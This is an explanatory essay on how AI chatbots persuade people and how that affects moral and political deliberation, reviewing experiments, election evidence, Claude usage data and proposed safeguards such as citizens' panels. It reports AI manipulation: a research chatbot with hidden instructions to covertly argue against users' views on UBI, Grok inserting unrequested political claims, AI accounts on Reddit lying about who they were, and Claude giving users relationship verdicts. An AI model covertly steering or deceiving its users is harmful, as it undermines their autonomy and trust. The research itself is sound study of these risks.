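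An AI assistant might reduce the forgetting by keeping a record of every argument and restating the losing side's case on request. People would still have to want to hear it, and a delegate who has just spent a month reaching a settlement may not want to.

An unexamined agreement can also shape later decisions on other questions. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer imagine a parliament that unanimously bans abortion because it regards embryos as human beings. Years later it has to decide whether scientists may use embryos in research. The same premise settles that question too, but nobody has argued about the premise since the ban, and few members remember the objections. A convention that agreed in its first week that digital minds can't suffer would rely on that premise when it decided whether people may copy them, sell them or switch them off.

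## Whether the effects appear in ordinary use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which people were paid to discuss a topic with an AI. Outside these experiments, people ask AI to fix a spreadsheet or plan a holiday, and may go weeks without raising a moral or political question. AI could therefore be very persuasive in experiments but change few minds in ordinary use.

A company could try to make its chatbot raise political topics that users hadn't asked about. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Those claims were easy to spot, but another company might be more subtle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a subtle attempt would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

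### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, and those who already had an AI assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked.

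The control group used an ordinary assistant. In the stealth group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The open-persuasion group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Then, in the final survey, they had one conversation about UBI with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

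Velez and colleagues chose UBI as a favorable topic for the stealth assistant because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs or money. But after five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never encountered UBI, and it came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

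| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI in a conversation that mentioned it | 54 | 212 |

The stealth effect of 0.034 SD only just differed from zero, and the one-point shift in support could easily have been due to chance. Suppose one assistant argued for UBI and another against it, and each moved everyone by the amounts in the table. In a swap comparison, the choice of assistant would account for about 11% of the variance in people's final views if the assistants argued openly, but only about 0.1% if they used stealth.

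### Why stealth persuasion did so little

The shortage of opportunities explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the stealth assistant shifted the views of people who received its arguments by 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of open persuasion. Some participants' earlier conversations had offered more openings to bring up UBI. The assistant presented its arguments to them more than twice as often as to those with few openings, but their views shifted no more.

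Perhaps 54 words in a conversation about something else are not very persuasive. The effect may also have faded. It was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the week before. This is only weak evidence of fading, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and people with recent openings may differ from the rest.

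Hidden instructions worked better when people were already discussing the topic. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to present social media positively to some of them and to be balanced with the others. The positive version made people's views 0.168 SD more favourable, and 0.101 SD of that remained three weeks later.

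Participants also partly noticed the stealth persuasion. Those in the stealth group rated the assistant about 0.12 SD more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the experiment. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make the assistant argue more often or more forcefully, which would make the bias easier to detect and might drive users away.

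Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Few people seem to start political conversations with chatbots themselves. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

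This is the best evidence against alarm, because it compares both kinds of persuasion among the same participants. But the researchers deliberately restrained the stealth assistant. They changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. They also acknowledge that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

### People who ask for moral help

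It is less clear that the result carries over to moral deliberation. Suppose a man spends three months talking to an assistant about whether to give away most of his savings. The assistant has a chance to influence him every evening, because he raises the question himself. He has chosen to give it sustained attention, as people in the open-persuasion group did when they took part in the final survey. But nobody has told his assistant to persuade him, and he can ask it for the strongest arguments on each side.

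Neither condition shows what would happen to him. The social media test comes closer, since participants set out to discuss a topic with an assistant and didn't know it was slanted. Its effect was about five times the stealth effect and about half that of open persuasion. But researchers had supplied the slant. The experiment doesn't show how far two ordinary assistants would make people's views diverge, because participants could switch freely between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

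The argument that chatbots cannot force anyone to listen is also weaker when an institution provides the assistant. A voter can ignore a chatbot's messages about universal basic income, but a delegate to a one-month constitutional convention may have to use the official assistant to get through the paperwork.

### Elections, bots and the problem of attention

If AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, one might expect its effects to show up in politics by now. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for them in the 2026 American midterms and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of that, but they lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20%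 of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

He found the same pattern in foreign influence campaigns. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread. Some operators were getting no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

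Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source. Simon also thinks it is hard to get people's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the AI's text costs almost nothing, so the saving is presumably modest because campaigns would still have to pay to reach people.

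The election results are weak evidence, however. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and polls can miss by four points for many reasons, easily enough to hide a one-point effect. Most of the money also bought ads, while the experiments tested conversations. Simon reports that in the large British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages. The influence campaigns that researchers and companies catch may be less effective than the ones they miss. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists recent reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and state-linked workers using it to create false identities, but cautions that such cases don't show how effective the influence is.

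At least one field test found AI more persuasive than earlier ratings had suggested. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. When OpenAI paid contractors to rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of that forum, their ratings placed it at only about the 78th percentile. Some of the Zurich accounts lied about who they were, and one pretended to be a rape victim. The experiment was widely criticised as unethical, but Linch points out that someone who wanted to misuse AI would probably lie as well.

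Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and movements. Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) adds that industries that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted AI no faster than other white-collar work. But Linch warns in the same essay that this could soon change, and that persuasion could entrench preferences people would not have reached through a better process of reflection.

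The Reddit result fits Tadepalli's explanation, because people on that forum had asked for someone to argue with them. People who want help with moral reflection also volunteer their attention, and they are often unsure what they think and have chosen an assistant they trust. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI. So the reasons Tadepalli and Simon give for expecting little persuasion in elections mostly don't apply to assisted reflection, and some suggest that people would be easier to persuade in that setting. Tadepalli limits his claim to politics and social media.

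*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that attention will remain an obstacle. It argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that benefits both sides and show them true evidence that it does. An AI could become superhumanly good at this without lying or manipulating anybody, and people would have good reason to listen to it. The argument works best when people already know what they want. If an assistant persuades a woman to change her pension plan, she can check whether she ends up with more money. But if it persuades her that money matters less than she thought, she can no longer use her old interests to judge whether it advised her well.

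### How often people hand moral judgements to Claude

Records of ordinary conversations show how often people already ask an AI to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them directly.

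They rated how far each user handed over value judgements, from none to severe. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks what Claude thinks but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, Claude regularly decides what is right or wrong, for example when the user asks whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgement and might say they trust only its ethical guidance.

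The classifiers rated 7,883 conversations, about one in 190, as moderate or severe, and fewer than one in a thousand as severe. Most of the 7,883 were about people in the user's life, and users often asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave. Almost all of these users had asked for a verdict, and few of them disagreed with it.

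The one-in-190 share is small partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software development. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. If there were 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, one in 190 would be more than 500,000 a day, although the rate may differ for other companies' assistants.

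In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those in which people handed over value judgements to a moderate or severe degree got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations with signs that the person had made a value judgement at odds with their own values were rated well below average, as one would expect, since those signs often included regret. Sharma and colleagues didn't ask the same users for another rating weeks later, so nobody knows how many came to regret a verdict they had first rated well.

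In the main sample, the researchers found no conversation in which Claude had clearly led someone to a value judgement at odds with their own values. But they could detect this only if the person said so in the same conversation. They would have missed someone who left her boyfriend on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later, or someone who never regretted it because her values had changed.

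Asking Claude for a verdict doesn't prove that the user got their conclusion from it, since many people who ask whether they were wrong to shout at their brother have already decided that they weren't. The classifications are also rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made them on a four-level scale, and more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but it could often have confused mild with moderate and still reached that figure.

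The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but users may have become more willing to defer to the AI or to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Influence too slow to notice

Each kind of evidence can miss effects that would matter for moral deliberation.

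| Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | How far an AI can move people who listen to it | How often people would choose such a conversation |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | An average shift of about 0.05 SD or more on a topic people didn't choose | Smaller shifts, and effects on people who ask for advice |
| Elections and influence campaigns | Very large shifts in votes, or posts that spread widely | Small shifts, and successful campaigns that nobody has uncovered |
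| Records of Claude conversations | How often people ask for verdicts and how they rate the answers | Whether their views changed, and what another assistant would have told them |

None of these methods would reveal an assistant that changed people's values slightly every month for years. Suppose it shifts its users' views by 0.01 SD a month towards one moral position. After eight weeks the shift would be about 0.02 SD, which the field experiment would usually fail to detect. Detecting it reliably with the same design would take roughly six times as many participants.

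Whether such a small push matters depends mainly on how fast it fades. Let a be the monthly push and r the share of earlier influence that survives each month. After t months, the total shift is:

a(1 − rᵗ) / (1 − r)

If only 40% of the effect survives each month, roughly what the British study found for policy views, the total levels off below 0.02 SD however long people use the assistant. After ten years, the total reaches about 0.46 SD if 98% survives each month and 1.2 SD if nothing fades. The weekly surveys in the field experiment did not show the stealth effect growing, but they measured views on UBI over a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about a value that someone discusses with an assistant every day.

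To measure slow influence directly, researchers would have to assign people different assistants and follow them for years. Some participants would drop out or switch, and companies would replace the models long before the study ended. If nearly everyone came to use a few assistants with the same slant, researchers would also have trouble finding a comparison group, since even people who never used an assistant would hear the same opinions from friends.

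## Safeguards for people who deliberate with AI

People can take precautions without waiting for long-term studies. Developers can change how an assistant behaves, researchers can compare its influence with a human standard, users can keep a record of their own reasons, and governments can limit which questions anyone may settle quickly. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on moral questions, so most of the evidence comes from classrooms and political surveys.

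### Assistants that ask before they answer

An assistant can begin by asking what a person thinks and why. Suppose a man asks whether to report a colleague who pads her expenses. The assistant withholds a verdict and asks what bothers him about reporting her, then whether his answer would change if they worked for a charity. He has to come up with the reasons himself, which might make up for people's tendency to argue back less when they know they are talking to a machine.

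*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this approach with student essays. Some students used MAIKE, a chatbot that analyses a student's argument, picks critical questions to ask about it and assesses each revision. Others used a control chatbot without this method. Both chatbots had instructions not to write or rewrite the essays, and the researchers introduced them in the same way so that students would expect the same help. This design isolates the effect of the questioning well, but because neither chatbot was supposed to supply answers, the trial doesn't test whether people think better with questions than with answers.

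A human can also supervise the assistant. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a family of Google models trained for teaching, with 165 pupils from five British secondary schools. A qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each message before the pupil saw it. The trial needed 17 teachers, about one for every ten pupils. Moral deliberation could use the same arrangement, but mistakes in a moral argument are harder to identify than mistakes in a sum, and someone supervising a discussion of euthanasia might just remove the arguments she disliked.

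Questions can also steer people, as the Hong Kong chatbot's did. An assistant that asks about the colleague's sick child will probably lead people to a different answer than one that asks who ends up paying for her dinners. An assistant that guides people with questions therefore needs the same swap comparison as one that argues, and its influence may be harder to notice because it never states a view.

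### The best case on each side

An assistant could instead give the strongest case for several positions, by default or on request. Making this compulsory could cause problems like those that *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (Manin, 2017) describes in American broadcasting. Until 1987, regulators required radio and television stations to present opposing views on controversial public issues. Some stations avoided controversial subjects so that nobody could sue them for breaking the rule. Repeated lawsuits also arose over what counted as an opposing view, and regulators never settled the question.

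If developers give an assistant strict instructions to be balanced, it might refuse to discuss abortion at all. If it does discuss a subject, somebody has to decide which positions deserve to be included. An assistant could present a lively debate between ecologists who want to protect species and ecologists who want to protect habitats, and never mention the suffering of individual animals.

People also read balanced material in a biased way. Manin describes an experiment in which psychologists gave the same studies of the death penalty to supporters and opponents, and each side became more convinced of its view. So an even-handed summary protects people from an assistant's selection of arguments, but it doesn't stop them from picking out the arguments that support what they already believe.

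### Advisers fitted to a person's values

An assistant can also avoid imposing its values by working from the user's. Lang compares generic advisers, which apply a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, with personalised ones. A personalised adviser would learn about its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps her online behaviour. It would then build models of who she is and who she wants to be, and give advice meant to narrow the gap. If she hopes to become a vegetarian and a host serves her meat, the adviser would consider how much she cares about animals and about courtesy.

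Lang sees several advantages in this. She can get advice without first choosing a moral theory, the advice takes account of her life, and the adviser can change as she does. But an adviser that can change raises what he calls the Anchoring Problem. If it holds her to the values she started with, it could stop her from growing, but if it follows whatever she currently values, it could mistake a moment of weakness for a real change in her values.

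An AI adviser fitted to someone's current values could entrench them. This is a serious danger for a long reflection, whose purpose is to find out which current values are mistaken. An adviser fitted to Aristotle's stated values might have made him a more consistent defender of slavery. But an adviser that freely updates its model of a person's values could talk her into a new value and then record the change as her own development.

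Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. If the user stops caring about animals, the adviser should ask whether she has reconsidered or is just tired of her diet, and point out where her behaviour doesn't fit the values she professes. It should not accept a radical change without an equally radical reason. This would require an adviser competent in every branch of philosophy, and the conversations used to detect bad influence might be the same ones that caused it. A dated statement of her values that the adviser cannot edit would help, especially if she sometimes showed it to a friend. Lang argues for joint reasoning on philosophical grounds, and it would take a trial lasting months to find out whether such advisers entrench people's values or change them.

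### Developers' rules for their own models

Developers already publish rules about influence. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer such a request from guesses about what people want to hear.

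OpenAI's rules for its models make a distinction similar to the one between extrapolated volition and assisted reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help him think it over, but it may not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

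That is a sensible rule, but it lets the model choose which considerations to raise, which is one of the main ways to steer someone. The default of objectivity also has a large exception. A company that builds an advice service on OpenAI's model can ask it to take a side, and the service's users might not find out. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

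According to Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue more than rules. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company tells Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views. A model with good judgement might cope better with situations that no rule covers, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when it had broken a rule.

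Both companies are describing how they hope their models will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A model could also follow every rule about balance and still shift most of its users' views in the same direction, so someone has to measure how those views change.

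### Comparing AI influence with human deliberation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest a way to judge a model's influence without first deciding which political opinions are right. They compare its effect on people's opinions with that of a deliberative poll, a procedure that political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. If a poll raised support for nuclear power and conversations with an AI lowered it, researchers would have reason to examine what the AI had told people.

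The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. It covers 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, elections, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, were not told to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel.

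About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. A typical rating moved by 0.94 points out of 10 on American policy and by 1.30 on chatbots, although some of this movement would be ordinary drift. On average, views shifted in the same direction as in the polls. The association was statistically significant for American policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it among people who talked about travel. These p-values don't measure how closely the shifts matched those in the polls.

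On American policy, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models flattered people more than their political opponents would have, though they did not test this.

The six models influenced people in much the same way. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. But participants liked some models much more than others. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. Someone who picks an assistant because she enjoys talking to it may therefore be influenced in much the same way as she would be by any other.

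The test could have missed moderate differences between models, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with any one model. Assuming the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average change on a proposal would have to differ by more than about 0.8 points between two models to stand out from chance. That is nearly as large as the typical change in a person's rating.

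Even a perfect match between the six models would not show whether they were giving people good information or sharing a bias. Comparing them with human deliberation in the polls can at least suggest which is more likely, because the polls took place without the models.

### Whether deliberative polls are the right standard

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that the benchmark relies on the assumption that people in the polls changed their minds mostly for good reasons, such as new information. But somebody has to write the briefing papers, and another random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. A model could also move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. The researchers therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and suggest treating a zero or negative correlation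 with the polls as a warning.

The standard is weaker still on moral questions. A deliberative poll on slavery in Aristotle's Athens, with a random sample of citizens, balanced papers and competing experts, would have included no slaves and might not have changed support for slavery at all. An assistant that convinced people slavery was wrong would have scored badly. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model's influence could be better than a poll's, and want people to investigate large differences one by one. That is reasonable for tax policy, but in Athens the investigators would also have been citizens and might have shared the sample's views on slavery.

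Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out issues such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. Organisers would have to run new polls before they could test models on new questions, such as whether people may copy digital minds. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to save time by having software simulate users for each new model, and running human experiments only when the simulation produces something unusual. They would first have to show that the simulation is reliable, since groups of language models tend to agree more than people do.

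The benchmark is still useful for a rapid deliberation, mainly as a warning. If an assistant pushed people's views on a policy in the opposite direction from every human panel, nobody should use it to write a constitution until they knew why.

### Habits that keep a person's reasons in view

A deliberator can write down her view, her reasons and what would change her mind before she opens an assistant. In the trolley experiments, people who had read ChatGPT's advice mostly believed they would have made the same judgement without it. A written record lets her check such a belief against what she thought before she read the advice. She might defend what she wrote out of pride, which is a reason to keep the record private. Nobody seems to have tested whether writing views down first reduces an assistant's influence on moral conclusions.

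The evidence that delay helps is mixed. A short pause didn't protect philosophers from framing, but AI persuasion on policy tends to fade, so someone who waits a month before a final decision will be less influenced by the conversation. However, she may forget a sound argument as easily as a slick one. Waiting probably helps most when she uses the time to hear from people who disagree.

The narrower partisan gap after deliberative polls is modest evidence that talking to people has an effect that talking to an AI does not, but the polls also had expert panels and took much longer, which may explain the difference. However, Manin reviews research showing that groups spend most of their time on information everyone already had, and are more biased than individuals towards evidence for what they already believe.

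She could also put the same question to assistants from several developers, which takes a few minutes and would expose an assistant with an unusual slant. The similar effects of the six models suggest that this would do little about a slant the assistants share. Asking one assistant to argue for each side may produce more variety than asking six for their opinions.

There is little direct evidence on when people should use AI in moral deliberation. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people worked on an ethical dilemma with AI forbidden, optional or compulsory. The researchers recruited 29 participants for a task of about 12 minutes, and they recruited each group separately instead of assigning people at random. They wanted to know how many perspectives people considered, a good question that would take a much larger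 randomised study to answer.

### Organised opposition

A group in which everyone is free to object may still hear no objections. Manin imagines a diverse assembly whose members all fear the same danger and are considering stronger police powers. Their different backgrounds help them find more reasons in favour, and nobody mentions the risks. He argues that deliberators should therefore organise opposition. When the Catholic Church considered making someone a saint, it required a devil's advocate to argue against it, even if nobody would have volunteered to do so. Similarly, when someone in ancient Athens proposed replacing a law, five elected citizens had to defend the existing law.

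His practical rules would suit AI-assisted deliberation well. Under them, each debate covers one question, and speakers argue about the merits of the proposal, declare any interest in it, and address the audience instead of trying to convert each other. An audience that had spent a week with the same assistant would hear objections from people whose job was to find what the assistant had left out.

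AI could make opposition easier to provide, but an early experiment is not encouraging. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compared discussion groups that had a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none, and scored how well people backed their claims with reasons and qualifications. The average score was 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian AI and 0.76 without AI, and only the supportive AI made a significant difference.

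This suggests that simply telling an AI to disagree won't improve a discussion, but it doesn't test Manin's proposal, since a teammate who keeps disagreeing is very different from two prepared speakers in front of an audience. The score also measured how people supported their claims, and someone can give excellent reasons for one side while ignoring the other.

Organised debate reduces many options to a choice for or against, which Manin partly welcomes because it makes a question easier to grasp. But on a moral question, the best answer may be a third one that neither speaker has a reason to mention.

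### Keeping competition away from deliberation

These habits take time, and a group that stops to think may lose ground to one that doesn't. In 2021, Christiano proposed removing this pressure by having people delegate competition to AI systems, which would earn money, negotiate and provide defence on their behalf. People could then work out what they wanted at a comfortable pace, and later tell their AI systems how to use the accumulated wealth and influence. He thought this more practical than pausing competition, which would require halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage. He imagined ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps a generation, but admitted that this might not be realistic.

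Christiano recognised that persuasion is the weak point of the plan, and he didn't think there was a clean solution. People need to talk to one another to deliberate well, but talking also lets them manipulate each other. They could deliberate in separate groups for a long time, but then they would learn less from each other and might not trust each other when they met again. They could also agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but someone would first have to define manipulation.

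One reader pointed out that loyal AI systems could make the problem worse. An AI that does exactly what its operator intends gives rivals a reason to change those intentions. If Alice's AI guards her factories perfectly, Bob's easiest way to get them may be to convince Alice that factories are vulgar and she should give them away, which her AI would then help her do.

Dai also suggested that modern standards of reasoning spread largely because societies without them lost wars or fell behind in living standards. If AI systems handled all the competition, a community could adopt terrible habits of thought without ever suffering the consequences. Christiano agreed that competition provides a useful check and that losing it would be frightening, but he still thought separating deliberation from competition was worthwhile overall.

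He also suggested restricting some binding commitments. Without a limit, a man who had spent an intense month with his assistant could tell it to devote his fortune permanently to one cause and to ignore him if he changed his mind. Existing law has milder restrictions of this kind. For example, Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by voting for the change twice, with a general election in between.

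A rule requiring a second vote a year later would protect people against persuasion that fades, because its influence would be much weaker by then, but not against an assistant that kept repeating its case all year. Whoever enforced the limits would also hold a great deal of power, and countries that rejected the limits could commit themselves first.

### A citizens' panel on wild animals

The following procedure combines several of these safeguards. Suppose a government asks a panel whether it should pay to vaccinate wild animals purely to spare them suffering. The organisers recruit 180 people and randomly assign them to three groups of 60. One group uses assistant A, another uses assistant B from a different developer, and the third uses no AI but gets a booklet written by advocates on both sides. Half of each group starts with the question of what people owe to wild animals, and the other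 half starts with the question of when it is right to interfere with nature.

The hours in the table are rough allowances, not measurements.

| Step | Hours per person | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a rating from 0 to 100 and the reasons for it | 1 | Gives each person a starting point to look back at | Untested as a protection in moral deliberation |
| Question the assigned assistant, or read the booklet | 2 | Supplies facts and arguments | AI corrects some false beliefs well, but its effect on the quality of moral judgement is unknown |
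| Check 20 factual claims | 1 | Catches false claims | Untested, and unlikely to catch omissions |
| Rate the question again in private | ¼ | Shows how far the assistants have pulled people apart | A standard method |
| Hear speakers for and against | 3 | Brings up what the assistants left out | Mostly theoretical |
| Discuss in groups of eight | 4 | Exposes people to one another's reasons | Deliberative polls, which also include experts and briefing papers |
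| Wait two weeks | 0 | Lets some of the persuasion fade | Effects on policy views fade, but a short pause did not reduce framing effects |
| Reread the first page, rate again and vote in private | ¾ | Lets people see what changed their minds | Untested |

People can check only a sample of the assistant's factual claims. At the pace of the full-speed AI that beat the debaters, two hours of conversation would contain about 300 checkable claims, which would take a person about 15 hours to check. If the assistant got one claim in ten wrong, checking 20 at random would still usually turn up at least one error.

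Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 50. After the conversations, the people who used assistant A average 58 and those who used assistant B average 49. The shared shift is 3.5 points, and the assistant-dependent shift is 4.5 points, up for A and down for B. With 60 people in each group, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 5.4 points, so the 9-point gap is probably real. If people vote yes whenever their rating is above 50, about 63% of the first group and 48% of the second would approve the vaccines.

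The organisers now tell everyone about the gap and publish the arguments that only one assistant raised. Perhaps assistant A described how vaccine baits cleared rabies from foxes, while assistant B focused on what happens when a population grows too large. Each discussion group has four people who used A and four who used B, so everyone meets someone who heard the other emphasis. The booklet group holds its discussions separately.

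In a good outcome, the two AI groups finish at 54 and 53, and the booklet group at 53. Neither the choice of assistant nor the choice between AI and a booklet then makes much difference to the average. But the AI groups could also finish at 58 and 57 with the booklet group still at 50. The gap between assistants would have closed because A's influence had spread to the people who used B. The organisers would have to read the records of the discussions to see whether A had supplied an important fact or just a catchy phrase, and they might disagree.

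Organisers should decide before the panel starts what they will do if users of the two assistants would still vote differently at the end. They could promise, for example, that the panel will then give no verdict and a new panel will try other assistants. Otherwise, organisers who like the panel's answer will be tempted to dismiss the difference.

### How much speed the safeguards give back

Each member of this panel spends 12 hours over about three weeks. Someone who only talked to an assistant for two hours, rated the question and voted would need 2¼ hours, or one afternoon, so the safeguards multiply each person's time by about five. Total time rises more because the comparison needs 180 people instead of 60. The panel takes 2,160 hours, sixteen times the 135 hours that 60 people with one unchecked assistant would need.

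Three weeks is still quick by the standards of human deliberation. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. If three weeks is enough, a panel that finishes in that time keeps much of the speed that AI offers.

The larger loss comes from the parts of deliberation that AI cannot speed up. Suppose a moral question would take a society ten years to settle, with nine spent learning and one spent talking it over and getting used to the answer. If AI makes the learning a hundred times faster, the whole process takes about 13 months, and even an infinitely fast AI could not bring it below a year. If Torges is right that people change what they value only through experience, the part AI cannot speed up might take five of the ten years, and no amount of computing power could make the process more than twice as fast.

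Writing down a first view takes an hour at most, and private ratings and random assignment take minutes, so there is little excuse for leaving these safeguards out of even a one-month convention. Giving people time to discover they were wrong takes much longer. It makes sense to save that for decisions that would be hard to undo, and to let people settle smaller matters quickly and set a date to review them. A government could fund wildlife vaccines for three years after one panel, but require several panels over a decade before releasing a genetic change that would spread permanently through a wild species.

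This approach depends on people recognising which decisions are hard to undo, and an assistant could influence that judgement too. Even a temporary constitution could be hard to undo, because the people who hold power under it may use the time to make it permanent.

It also depends on rivals accepting the same delays. If one country lets its delegates reflect for three weeks and another's delegates make up their minds in an afternoon, the second country gains an advantage, because it could spend the remaining time using its own AI to persuade everyone else.
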